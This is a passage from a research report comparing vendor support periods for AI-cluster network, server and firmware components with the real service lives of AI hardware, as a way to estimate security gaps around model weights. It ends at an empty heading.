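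Anyone still running Cumulus Linux on a Broadcom-based switch has had no operating-system support for about a year. This is easy to overlook because the hardware contract may still be running. Many of these switches can run another operating system, which costs less than buying a new switch, but the operator has to install and configure it on each one.

Cumulus Linux support can also depend on another manufacturer's decision to stop selling a switch. Under NVIDIA's *Hardware Support Policy*, if that happens, NVIDIA supports Cumulus Linux on the switch until the end of the extended-support cycle for the major version current at that time. NVIDIA's *Cumulus Linux Release Versioning and Support Policy* gives each extended-support release three years of security updates and critical bug fixes. If a manufacturer announces the end of sale shortly before NVIDIA moves to a new major version, its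 customers can miss the new version's entire support cycle.

### Arista, Cisco and Juniper

Operators with Ethernet clusters often buy switches from Arista, Cisco or Juniper. All three companies use a five-year period for at least some hardware, but their commitments to fix software usually end earlier. The table below compares Arista's policies, Cisco's *End-of-Life Policy* and Juniper's policy. Periods are counted from end of sale unless otherwise noted.

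| Vendor | Software fixes | What follows | Hardware support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arista, most products | 3 years | Reasonable efforts on critical security flaws until year 5 | 5 years |
| Arista, selected products | 2 years | Reasonable efforts on critical security flaws until year 3 | 3 years |
| Cisco, operating systems | 1 year, then 2 more where fixes are available | Technical help with the final release until hardware support ends | 5 years |
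| Juniper | Until the End of Engineering date in the product's notice | Technical help and access to existing software | Until the End of Support date in the notice |

Arista's commitment in the later years is weak. It offers to help customers "mitigate" critical vulnerabilities that Arista itself has identified, which can mean changing settings while leaving the flaw in place. In an earlier version of its three-year plan, Arista said that fixes for critical vulnerabilities would be available through end of life. It now offers only "commercially reasonable efforts" after the second year.

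The policy already affects new purchases. Arista's *End of Sale* notices set 3 February 2027 as the last order date for two models in its 7060X5 series of data-centre switches. If they fall under the five-year policy, as most Arista products do, bug fixes will end in February 2030 and all support in February 2032. A customer who orders one in January 2027 and keeps it for six years would then receive bug fixes for only about half that time.

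Cisco's general policy looks stricter than Arista's, but its notices for individual products can list longer support. Cisco will stop selling its 6400 Series Fabric Interconnects, which link its servers to the network, on 22 December 2026. It will end ordinary software maintenance a year later but lists vulnerability and security support until 31 December 2031. That is five years after sales end, while the general policy would suggest three at most. Owners should check the exact product's notice before relying on the general policy.

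Juniper's "End of Support" date is easy to misread because Juniper stops committing to bug fixes earlier, at "End of Engineering". Between the two dates, customers can still call Juniper's engineers. Each release of Juniper's operating system also has its own dates. Juniper Networks' *Junos OS Dates & Milestones* lists five years of engineering support for version 24.4, until December 2029, and general support for six months after that. Version 23.1 had nine months of engineering support. An operator that installed 23.1 on a new switch and never upgraded it would have run out of patches within a year, regardless of the hardware's support dates.

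Juniper also warns that third-party firmware in its products may follow the schedules of the companies that supply it. Support under Juniper's "five year" model can end less than five years after the last order date. Juniper Networks' *Junos Space Appliance Hardware Dates & Milestones* lists a management appliance on that model with a last order date in July 2021 and an end of support in March 2026, four years and eight months later.

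### The networks around A100, H100 and Blackwell GPUs

The table shows the NVIDIA adapters and InfiniBand switches that operators typically install with each generation of GPU, though many clusters use Ethernet instead. HDR, NDR and XDR are InfiniBand generations that run at 200, 400 and 800 gigabits per second.

| GPU systems | Typical adapters | Typical InfiniBand switches | Long-term firmware |
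|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | ConnectX-6 | HDR | 2024 branch; missing from the 2025 branch |
| H100 | ConnectX-7 | NDR | 2025 branch |
| Blackwell (B200, GB200, B300, GB300) | ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, BlueField-3 | NDR or XDR | 2025 branch; some systems need separate packages |

Adapters and switches bought with H100s will probably be supported for a six-year life. The 2025 branch began in October 2025, so three years of maintenance would last until about October 2028. An H100 cluster installed in 2023 and kept for six years would need one further branch that supports its adapters and switches. NVIDIA will probably provide one, since NDR switches are still on sale and are also used in Blackwell clusters.

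Owners of Blackwell systems can't always use the network adapter firmware that NVIDIA posts for other customers. When NVIDIA (2026) released firmware for the ConnectX-6 Lx in June, it told "GB/B customers", apparently those with Grace Blackwell and Blackwell systems, to use a designated package instead. A fix in the general release may therefore reach them on a different date. NVIDIA (2025) sells a support package for its GB-series systems that covers the software of BlueField-3, ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 adapters.

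The broader package that NVIDIA offered at the same time for GPUs and networks covers HDR, NDR and XDR models but not the older EDR switches from the 2022 notice. If the five-year norm holds, EDR switches should have service until April 2028. Their owners may still have service under another contract, but they would need to check.

The A100's network is the most likely of the three to lose firmware fixes while still in use. The 2025 long-term branch does not include the original ConnectX-6 or the chip in HDR switches. NVIDIA (2025) released long-term HDR firmware in July, which appears from its version number to belong to the 2024 branch. If that branch ends around October 2027, it will just cover an A100 cluster installed in late 2021 and kept for six years. A cluster installed in 2023 and kept as long would still have about two years to run when the branch ended.

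Lenovo Press' *NVIDIA Quantum InfiniBand Switches* (2026) also listed HDR switches as available to order in June. If NVIDIA was still selling them too, the five-year norm would extend their hardware support until at least mid-2031. NVIDIA could then be replacing broken HDR switches for more than three years after the end of the last long-term branch with firmware for their chip. It might extend that branch, as it did the 2022 one, or fix serious flaws in ordinary releases. A customer who orders an HDR switch now should ask NVIDIA to state in writing when firmware support will end, because the hardware contract doesn't set that date.

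## How long server platforms and their management controllers are supported

Besides the firmware on its GPUs and network adapters, a server has two kinds of firmware from its own maker, the BIOS and the BMC firmware. Both often include code from processor companies and specialist firmware companies. A server can therefore stop getting fixes because its maker stops publishing updates or because one of these suppliers stops fixing its code.

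### Cisco's H100 server

Cisco (2025) gave customers less than three months to place final orders when it withdrew the H100 version of its UCS C885A M8, a server for large AI models. It announced the withdrawal on 24 April 2025, took the last orders on 19 July and set the last shipment for 19 October. Routine software maintenance ended on 19 July 2026. All remaining support, including security support, will end on 31 July 2030.

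A customer who ordered on the last day and keeps the server for four years from then will retire it a year before security support ends. Keeping it for five years leaves 12 days of security support at retirement, and keeping it for six means running it for almost a year without security fixes. If the years run from delivery instead, a server shipped on the last possible day and kept for five years would outlast its support by about eleven weeks.

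Cisco's definitions leave unclear what support it will provide in the four years after July 2026. Once software maintenance ends, its engineers "will no longer develop, repair, maintain, or test the product software", yet Cisco "may" still release security fixes until 2030. Cisco probably means that it will repair serious flaws but stop producing routine updates. It does not promise to fix any particular flaw.

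Owners also need to keep their service contracts running, because an owner who lets one lapse now probably can't get another. The last date to buy a contract for a server that had none was in July 2026, and the last date to renew one is in October 2029.

The H100s in these servers will probably get new drivers until about 2033, three years after Cisco's support for the server ends.

### What other server makers promise

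Other makers' commitments are shorter or vaguer. Supermicro has a written policy, but a moderator on Dell's support forum says Dell publishes no end dates for its PowerEdge servers. HPE's *Service Pack for ProLiant (SPP) Warranty/Support Agreement Validation* and NVIDIA's data sheet for DGX servers (2020) specify which updates require a contract, but not how many years updates will continue. Lenovo's *AMI MegaRAC SP-X BMC Vulnerabilities* explains where customers can find BMC fixes.

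| Server maker | How long security fixes continue | Access without a warranty or contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, C885A M8 with H100 | Until 31 July 2030 | Support requires a contract or warranty |
| Supermicro | Three years after the end-of-life announcement, for critical and high-severity flaws | Downloads stay up for at least eight years after the announcement |
| Dell, PowerEdge | No published date; "about 5-7 years" according to a moderator | Firmware downloads remain open |
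| HPE, ProLiant | No stated period | BMC firmware, security firmware and drivers, but not the BIOS |
| Lenovo | No stated period | Fixes on the support site; the largest cloud customers ask their representative |
| NVIDIA, DGX | No stated period | Latest operating system, drivers and firmware only for contract customers |

Supermicro's three years of support start when it announces the end of life, whereas Arista and NVIDIA's networking business count from the end of sale. A server that arrived on the day of the announcement and stayed in use for six years would spend the last three outside the policy. Customers who order after the announcement get less than three years of support. Supermicro commits to continued support only for flaws that score at least 7 on the standard ten-point severity scale, and says it "may" issue patches or other mitigations for them. It keeps old downloads available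 for eight years, so an owner could still download firmware from its website five years after the last security fix.

Dell's figures are informal and conflict. The moderator who mentioned five to seven years in June 2025 was answering a forum user whose customers kept asking for a written policy. In 2023, another Dell moderator wrote that the company stops releasing new firmware at a server's end of service life, usually five years after the server's release. If that is right, someone who buys a model two years after its release usually gets three years of firmware updates.

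HPE gives its BMC firmware, called iLO, to owners without a contract, but not its BIOS or the firmware for the CPLD, a small programmable chip on the main board. Only customers with a warranty or contract can get its complete update package. The restriction predates HPE's split from Hewlett-Packard. *HP Clarifies New Firmware Policy for ProLiant Users* (Burt, 2014) describes the complaints when the company announced it would stop giving firmware to customers without a warranty or contract. HPE now exempts "safety and security firmware", but a security fix that comes only inside a BIOS update may still require a contract.

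In 2020, NVIDIA required every DGX buyer to take out a support contract, which the buyer could renew each year. If those terms still apply, an owner who stopped renewing would have no right to the January 2026 package that repaired the DGX A100's baseboard management controller (BMC).

### Processor microcode

Server makers cannot fix every flaw in the host processor themselves, because some fixes require changes to microcode, the low-level code inside the processor that controls how it carries out instructions. Intel and AMD write the microcode for their own processors, which reject any update without a valid cryptographic signature from the manufacturer. A server maker can test a microcode update and include it in a BIOS release, but it cannot write its own once the processor's maker stops issuing them. A ten-year support promise from a server maker would therefore not guarantee ten years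 of processor fixes.

Intel's *Lighttpd* (2024) warns that products past their "End of Servicing Updates" cutoff may get no more functional or security updates. Intel sets this cutoff separately for each product, so an owner has to look it up for the exact processor.

AMD's record gives a rough idea of how long it supports server processors. The DGX A100 uses processors from the EPYC 7002 series, which AMD launched in 2019. More than six years later, the server's January 2026 package included fixes for flaws that AMD had reported. This is weak evidence of how much longer AMD will continue its support.

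A server maker can also stop releasing BIOS updates, or fall behind, while the processor company is still producing fixes. Linux can load newer microcode each time it starts, so an owner can install some processor fixes without a new BIOS. Other processor firmware, such as the code for AMD's built-in security processor, is normally updated only through the BIOS.

The wait for an update can vary by processor, even from the same server maker. For a group of BIOS flaws, GIGABYTE had already released updates for the third to fifth generations of Intel's Xeon Scalable processors. It planned updates for the EPYC 7002 series for August 2025 and had no date for NVIDIA's Grace processor. Age alone does not explain the differences, because Grace is newer than the third-generation Xeons that already had an update. An owner with several processor types may have to leave part of a cluster unpatched for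 months after updates for the rest are available.

### DGX-1 and DGX-2

NVIDIA has ended support for two of its AI servers, so the length of that support can be measured. The V100 version of the DGX-1 came out in 2017, and the DGX-2, which also uses V100s, in 2018. Both run DGX OS, NVIDIA's version of Ubuntu Linux for these machines.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for DGX OS 7 date the end of support for the DGX-1 and DGX-2 to August 2025, but they also record that NVIDIA dropped both servers in the first version 7 release, in January 2025. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2025) for DGX OS 6 still listed both as supported in the middle of that year. NVIDIA probably never supported them on version 7 and ended support on version 6 in August. If so, the DGX-1 had about eight years of support from launch and the DGX-2 about seven.

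Park Place Technologies' *NVIDIA End Of Life List* gives a much earlier date, 25 June 2023, for both. Park Place sells maintenance as a cheaper alternative to NVIDIA's contracts, so early end dates help its business. Its date may also refer to hardware service, which can end before software updates do. NVIDIA's own date is the better guide to when fixes stopped.

The DGX-1 and DGX-2 lost support almost three years before their V100s, which will lose it in June 2028. An owner could install ordinary Linux and a current driver, but would still need NVIDIA to fix flaws in the BIOS and BMC. SecurityWeek reports an earlier group of BMC flaws that affected the DGX-1 most. NVIDIA still supported both servers then, and released fixes for them before it had one for the newer DGX A100, whose owners waited until the second quarter of 2021. NVIDIA would probably not fix a similar flaw found in the DGX-1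 or DGX-2 today.

If NVIDIA supports the DGX A100 for seven or eight years, as it did these two, support for that server will end in 2027 or 2028. Driver support for the A100 GPU will probably last until about 2031. NVIDIA still supports the server. The August *Release Notes* (2026) for DGX OS 8 include the DGX A100 but exclude the DGX Station A100, a workstation with the same type of GPU. The DGX A100's newest firmware package was still the one from January, while the H100, H200 and B200 servers had packages that, judging by their numbers, appear to date from July. NVIDIA's list of matching adapter firmware also omits the ConnectX-6, the adapter in many DGX A100s.

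An owner who has neglected updates needs several steps to catch up. A DGX A100 on an early release of DGX OS 6 has to move to version 6.3.2 and then 7.6.0 before it can run version 8. Upgrading to a new release of DGX OS 7 also leaves the GPU on its old driver branch, so NVIDIA tells owners on R570 or earlier to move to R580 manually.

### One BMC supplier, many brands

AMI sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC to server makers, which adapt it to their own machines. A flaw in MegaRAC can therefore affect servers from many brands. Each maker has to build AMI's fix into its own update, which is one reason BMC fixes arrive late.

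In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login on a BMC's management interface and create an administrator account. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirms the flaw on machines from HPE, ASUS and ASRock Rack and estimates that it affected more than a dozen manufacturers. The HPE machine was the Cray XD670, a server for AI and supercomputing. HPE's usual iLO policy can't be used to determine how long this server's BMC will be supported, because the BMC runs AMI's code.

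Eclypsium scored the flaw 10, the maximum severity, where the management interface is open to the internet, and found roughly 1,000 BMCs exposed that way. It scored the flaw 9.6 where an attacker must first reach the local network. Clusters that hold model weights should fall into the second group, since operators usually keep management traffic on a separate network.

Manufacturers varied widely in how quickly they passed on AMI's fix. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, a reposted Network World article, dates the fix to 11 March 2025. HPE released its update the same month and Lenovo on 17 April. GIGABYTE's advisory, *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), followed on 25 April, and ASUS updates for four motherboards appeared only around June. NetApp (2025) still had no fix for its affected storage servers on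 9 April and told customers to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict access to it.

On 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that American federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the makers' fixes or workarounds, or to stop using the product if there were none. If the maker no longer supported an affected BMC, an agency might therefore have had to retire the whole server.

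Older equipment did not always fare worse. GIGABYTE released updates for boards with the AST2500, an older BMC chip, and for boards with its successor. NetApp found that some of its older storage servers were unaffected because their BMC firmware did not contain the flaw. Neither company named an older model it had refused to fix, though NetApp was still investigating several.

In the clearest refusals, Intel and Lenovo declined to fix a different flaw in MegaRAC because the affected products had reached end of life. The flaw came from lighttpd, an open-source web server that AMI had built into the firmware. Lighttpd's developers fixed it in 2018 without issuing a public warning, and AMI did not add the fix to MegaRAC. Binarly's *How an Old Bug in Lighttpd Gained New Life in AMI BMC* (2024) reports that four models still contained the flaw six years later: Intel's M70KLP and Lenovo's HX3710,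 HX3710-F and HX2710-E. Intel confirmed that the M70KLP would get no further updates.

The Intel server went on sale a few years after lighttpd's developers fixed the flaw, so it was vulnerable throughout its supported life and remained so afterwards. The flaw is less serious than the login bypass. It lets an attacker read parts of the BMC's memory, which may help with another attack. The four models show how makers treat products they no longer support, but they are general-purpose servers, so they don't show how many AI servers have this problem. Sarvepalli, writing for the American disclosure centre CERT/CC, advises owners of such equipment to replace it or restrict access to it.

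Owners may find it hard to tell whether they have an affected server. The Network World article names Supermicro among the manufacturers that use MegaRAC, but Fischer, in *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*, written for the server seller Thomas-Krenn, states that the login bypass does not affect Supermicro-based systems. Dell servers are also unaffected, because Dell writes its own BMC firmware. Owners also cannot assume that a server is safe because its maker does not list it. Fsas Technologies (2025), which publishes security notices for Fujitsu servers, explains in one notice that any product missing from the list is already out of service.

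Some servers depend on a longer chain of suppliers. *AMI MegaRAC BMC multiple vulnerabilities* (2025), a notice from the French supercomputer maker Eviden, covers flaws that became public in 2022. Eviden revised it heavily in March 2024 to reflect new bulletins from AMI and GIGABYTE, and was still updating it in June 2025. To capture these dependencies, an inventory needs to record the BMC firmware's supplier and version as well as the server's brand.

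### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

A server with an old BIOS may be unable to use a fix that another vendor has already released. Secure Boot checks the signature on each program the server runs while starting up. One of these programs, the expansion ROM in a network adapter's firmware, lets the server start from a disk image on the network. The BIOS runs it only if its signature traces back to a certificate the BIOS trusts.

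Microsoft is replacing the certificate for signing boot code that it issued in 2011, which expired in June 2026, with one from 2023. According to NVIDIA (2026), its January firmware for the ConnectX-7 was the last it signed with the 2011 certificate, and from February it signed new releases only with the 2023 one. NVIDIA warned that boot code might fail to load on servers that had not added the new certificate by 27 June.

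If a server doesn't trust the 2023 certificate, new adapter firmware may install successfully, but the BIOS may refuse to run the firmware's boot code. The server might still work normally if it starts from its own disk, because the operating system loads a separate driver for the adapter, but it might not start at all if it starts over the network. Old adapter firmware is not affected in the same way. Supermicro says the change will not stop existing machines from starting after 2026.

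Supermicro added the new certificate through BIOS updates for its X12, X13 and X14 boards, which support Intel processors from about 2020 onwards. A few of these updates are available only on request. In its notice, Supermicro promises a list for AMD-based boards "shortly" and does not mention Intel boards older than the X12. Owners of those older boards may still be able to add the certificate by hand in the BIOS settings, but they would have to test this on each model.

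If that fails, the owner can keep the old adapter firmware and its known flaws, or turn off Secure Boot and lose the check on everything else that runs at startup. An HPE ProLiant owner without a support contract can download drivers and controller firmware for free, but if the server needs a BIOS update to trust the new certificate, the owner may have to pay for that update before using the free downloads.

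## How long AI hardware stays in service

The end of support for a server matters only if its owner is still using it on that date. Most public figures on how long AI hardware lasts come from company accounts, which give its depreciable life, the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost. A machine's economic life ends when it no longer earns enough to justify its cost. Either can differ from its service life, which is how long it stays in use. An owner can write the cost of a server down to nothing and keep running it for years, or scrap it early and take the loss.

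### What companies assume in their accounts

Large cloud companies used to assume that servers would last three or four years. They now assume five or six, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026). The table shows the changes since 2022 at five of the largest buyers of AI servers, and the figure for CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs.

| Company | Changes to the assumed life of servers | Latest figure |
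|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 to 5 years in January 2022; 5 to 6 in January 2024; back to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 | 5 to 6 years |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years, with its 2022 results | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years in 2022 | 6 years |
| Meta | 4 to 4.5 years, then to 5, during 2022; 5.5 for most servers in January 2025 | 5.5 years for most |
| Oracle | 5 to 6 years from the start of its 2025 financial year | 6 years |
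| CoreWeave | None listed | 6 years, in its loan terms |

Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes the reasons Amazon gave in its filings for lengthening and later shortening the useful life of its equipment. Amazon attributed the 2022 extension to better hardware, software and data-centre designs. In 2025 it shortened the useful life of "a subset" of its servers and networking equipment, citing the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI. Amazon does not identify the subset, though its reason suggests AI servers. The cut added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year.

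Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed the company's 2022 extension to software that made the equipment more efficient to operate, according to The Stack. In the filing that Behind the Balance Sheet quotes, Oracle cited only an assessment of useful lives. Meta also cited such an assessment for its 2025 extension, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

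Amazon and Meta therefore moved in opposite directions in the same month, though they may not have been describing the same equipment. Meta's 2022 extensions applied only to servers that did not run AI, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta Will Run its Servers For Up to 5 Years*. Meta's annual reports then gave a useful life of four to five years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* quotes the 2025 report as extending the useful life of "most" servers and network assets, which may or may not include the AI servers.

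Two companies could properly report different useful lives for identical servers. Cooper explains that accounting rules define useful life as the period for which the company itself expects to use the asset. The reported figure therefore roughly reflects the owner's plans, so it is weak but real evidence of service life. Those plans can change, as when Amazon decided in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million. International rules require companies to give the main parts of a machine separate lives, but American rules don't, so under American rules one figure may cover a server's GPUs, network adapters and other parts.

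The six companies appear not to have changed their figures in 2026. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter reports no new change, and Hudson Labs' compilation of recent filings contains none for the others, though it could have missed one. The compilation also shows two smaller companies, DigitalOcean and Fastly, catching up with the large ones by moving from five years to six. theCUBE Research, however, expects the largest companies to move from six years to five because NVIDIA is releasing new chips more quickly.

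In 2026, Meta extended the service life of some non-AI servers from its usual six years to seven because memory chips were scarce, according to Calcalist. Both periods are longer than the 5.5 years Meta uses in its accounts.

### The dispute over economic life

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of overestimating how long their equipment lasts. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By that estimate Oracle would overstate its 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%, according to *The Useful Life Question*.

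Burry puts the real replacement cycle at two to three years. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), NVIDIA replied that its customers assume a service life of four to six years, based on how long the chips have lasted and how heavily they are used. NVIDIA has an interest in the longer figure, since customers would pay less for chips they expected to replace sooner.

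Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates supports the shorter figure. He estimates that an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, which puts its economic life at about three years (Tully, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, 2026). Tully adds that the hardware can physically run much longer, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gives a useful life of five to six years for the company's chips, servers and networking gear.

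Brightman's test counts the purchase price and the cost of capital against the GPU, which matter to someone deciding whether to buy one. An owner who has already paid for it mainly needs to know whether it earns more than it costs to run. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, estimates that power and space cost about $0.40 an hour and that a one-year H100 contract brings in $2.35 an hour. At 70% use, an H100 bought in 2023 would still earn about $12,000 a year after running costs in its fourth through sixth years.

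The two calculations disagree partly because they treat the purchase price differently, but they probably also assume different rents. Even after depreciation, Zeoli's H100 still makes a profit of about $5,300 in its sixth year. Rents have been hard to predict. One-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and rose 38% in the next five months.

The better argument for short service lives is that electricity is limited. Brightman points out that large operators are short of power and that each new generation of chips does far more work per watt. An old GPU that still earns money may therefore be using power with which a new one could do more work. This would give an operator a reason to remove working machines, but only if it could get enough new ones. When demand exceeds the supply of new chips, as it did in early 2026, operators have reason to run both.

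Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that old chips that still work do not settle the accounting dispute, because they do not prove that a company spread their cost correctly or that the purchase paid off. The security question is simpler because a chip needs patches for as long as it runs, even if it was a poor investment.

### When cloud companies retire GPUs

Cloud companies' announcements of when customers will lose access to an old GPU are some of the best public evidence of service life. The dates below come from Google's notices, except for the V100's retirement date on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which comes from Zeoli.

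| GPU | Released | Withdrawn from rental | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Google, May 2024 | 9 to 10 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Google, September 2026 | About 10 years |
| V100 | 2017 | Azure, September 2025; no date at Google | About 8 years at Azure |
| A100 | 2020 | No date at Google | 6 years so far |

Zeoli gives about seven years for the K80 and nine for the P100. These figures seem to count from when cloud companies began renting out the chips, so they are closer to service life than the time since release would be. They still describe a GPU model rather than any one machine, because a cloud company may have added or replaced cards along the way.

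NVIDIA shipped the last P100 in April 2019, so unless Google had kept spares in storage, every P100 it was still renting out in September 2026 had been in use for about seven years or more. That is longer than the service life any of the six companies assumes in its accounts. This doesn't show what share of Google's P100s lasted that long.

Operators also describe old chips in heavy use. According to Zeoli, Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised. NVIDIA's chief financial officer has made a similar statement about the A100. Rajgopal reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. All three companies benefit when investors believe chips last, so their statements deserve some caution.

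A contract is better evidence of service life, because a customer is paying to use the hardware. According to Zeoli, CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 for A100s that runs to 2029, when an A100 installed in 2021 would be about eight years old. The contract outlasts NVIDIA's current commitment to support the A100's drivers, which ends in July 2028.

Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and the price has since fallen to between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli estimates that this is still about three times the cost of running one. That margin explains why CoreWeave would keep its A100s.

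### Failure rates

GPUs could also leave service because they break. Some critics say they last one to three years under heavy use, a claim that Zeoli traces to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Another common figure, a failure rate of 9% a year, comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these stoppages and faults in GPU memory caused 72. Together that is about nine stoppages a year per hundred GPUs. But Meta counted interruptions rather than GPUs taken out of service, and technicians can clear most memory errors with a restart.

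Records of replaced cards give much lower rates. Delta, a cluster at the American supercomputing centre NCSA, had 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Its staff replaced six cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. If those rates stayed constant, about 2% of the A100s and 5% of the H100s would fail in six years.

Delta's H100 rate is based on two replacements in five months, and neither group was old enough to show whether failures increase with age. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a recorded double-bit error, a memory fault that the hardware can detect but not correct. That figure excludes other faults, but wear still seems unlikely to take many GPUs out of service before their support ends.

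Nobody has yet observed a large group of H100s late in their service life. Zeoli calculates that if GPUs last six years and a fleet grows by 50% a year, 61% of its GPUs are two years old or younger, compared with 33% in a fleet that isn't growing. Rapid growth therefore lowers the equipment's average age even though the oldest machines stay in service.

A reasonable central estimate for the service life of an AI server at a large operator is six years, with some machines lasting seven to nine. A GPU may do the most demanding work for three years, but few of the observations suggest that owners then switch it off.

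### A second job in the same rack

Companies usually want their newest GPUs for training frontier models, the most capable ones. When a newer generation arrives, the older GPUs can move to smaller research projects or to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. theCUBE Research describes this reuse as a reason GPUs stay in service for a long time.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) observe in *The Second Contract* that operators rarely dismantle or move a rack once they have connected it to power, cooling and the network. When a contract ends, the operator sells the machine's hours to the same customer at a new price or to another customer. The server keeps its BMC and adapters and stays connected to the same switches, while all of these components get closer to the end of their vendor support.

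A machine can remain just as sensitive after it moves from training to inference. A company may train a model on one cluster but run it on many, each of which needs a copy of the weights. Older GPUs may run smaller or older models that are worth less to a thief, but an operator short of new chips might also use them for its best model. Research machines can also hold valuable weights, because researchers work with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

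Security arrangements may also not have been fully updated when the use of a machine changed. An operator that isolated a cluster for a training run has to give users some route to it when switching it to inference. Old firmware that outsiders could not reach during training may then be easier to attack.

Some hardware changes owners. According to National Law Review, an H100 may sell for less than half the price of a new one by its third year, which makes it affordable for smaller companies and universities. However, Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, and many owners are not free to sell. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, cannot sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business under their loan agreements. Borrowers typically repay such loans over three to five years, according to Zeoli, so these servers would mostly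 reach the second-hand market late in their support periods.

A new owner of used hardware does not get a new support period and may not get a support contract at all. Cisco, for example, no longer offers new contracts for its H100 server.

Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that handles used electronics, argues that operators should plan for the next use of AI hardware before they install it, as Vincent reports in *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (2026). Re-Teck would profit from this advice, but it makes sense for security too. A seller could record firmware versions and support dates and pass them on with the machine.

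### Switches and management servers

A cluster's other equipment may stay in use after its GPUs are retired. In 2022 Amazon assumed that networking equipment would last six years and servers five, up from five and four. In 2024 it raised the figure for servers to six, which removed the difference. This suggests that Amazon had expected networking equipment to last about a year longer than servers, though these figures are accounting assumptions rather than measurements of how long the equipment stayed in use.

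How long a switch stays in service probably depends on its job. Switches that carry data between GPUs have to keep pace with each new GPU generation. The management network, which connects BMCs to administrators, carries little traffic, so an operator that replaces the GPUs in a hall could leave that network in place and connect the new servers to it.

Management servers, which schedule jobs, store administrators' credentials and install software on the rest of the cluster, also gain little from new AI chips. They resemble Meta's ordinary servers. According to All About Industries' *Decommissioned, But Not Obsolete*, Meta says it typically replaces servers after five to seven years, while memory modules last 10 to 14 years. It has begun moving modules from old servers into new ones. These figures are not specific to management servers, on which public evidence is scarce. The age of management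 servers matters because an intruder who controls one may be able to reach every GPU server it manages, including new ones.

### What accounts cannot show about model weights

Company accounts group equipment too broadly to reveal the age of a particular cluster. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, according to its 2025 annual report (reproduced by edgar.tools, 2026), and land, buildings and related assets make up the rest. This figure does not separate accelerators from ordinary servers or new machines from old ones. Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public data and assumptions to estimate the ages of its AI chips. Rajgopal chose Meta partly because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have.

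Even a complete list of hardware ages would not identify the machines that hold valuable model weights. Meta could use one server to rank advertisements and an identical one, bought on the same day, to store its best model, and it would depreciate both in the same way. An old storage server with a copy of a new model may be worth more to a thief than a rack of new GPUs running a model that anyone can download.

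A server and the model weights on it may also belong to different companies. Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave depreciates the servers it rents to Microsoft, but the models on them may belong to Microsoft or to one of Microsoft's customers. To find its weights on ageing equipment, a model's owner would need CoreWeave's hardware and firmware records as well as its own records of where it has put copies.

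## How much unsupported equipment may remain in clusters that hold weights

No operator, auditor or survey appears to have published an inventory of unsupported equipment in AI clusters, so its share can only be estimated. Broader figures are a poor substitute. CIO Africa cites estimates that nearly half of the network equipment in businesses worldwide was ageing or obsolete around 2020, but adds that the data are too thin to compare sectors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security company VulnCheck found that more than four in ten of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2025 involved products at or probably at end of life. That figure counts vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how many old machines are in use.

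The most useful public data are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database by the research group Epoch AI with estimates of how many AI chips of each type companies have sold. It does not subtract chips that owners have since retired or cover BMCs, network adapters or switches.

A few companies could replace most of the estimate by counting their own equipment. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also notes that cloud companies own nearly all the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use, so those two companies could not produce a full inventory alone.

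### The support gap of one component

The support gap can be written as a formula:

support gap = the later of zero and (end of service − end of security support)

Each component needs its own calculation. Security support for Cisco's H100 server ends in July 2030, so if the owner retires the server in July 2031, the gap for its firmware is one year. The GPUs inside will probably get drivers until about 2033, about two years after the server retires, so their gap is zero.

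### How growth hides old machines

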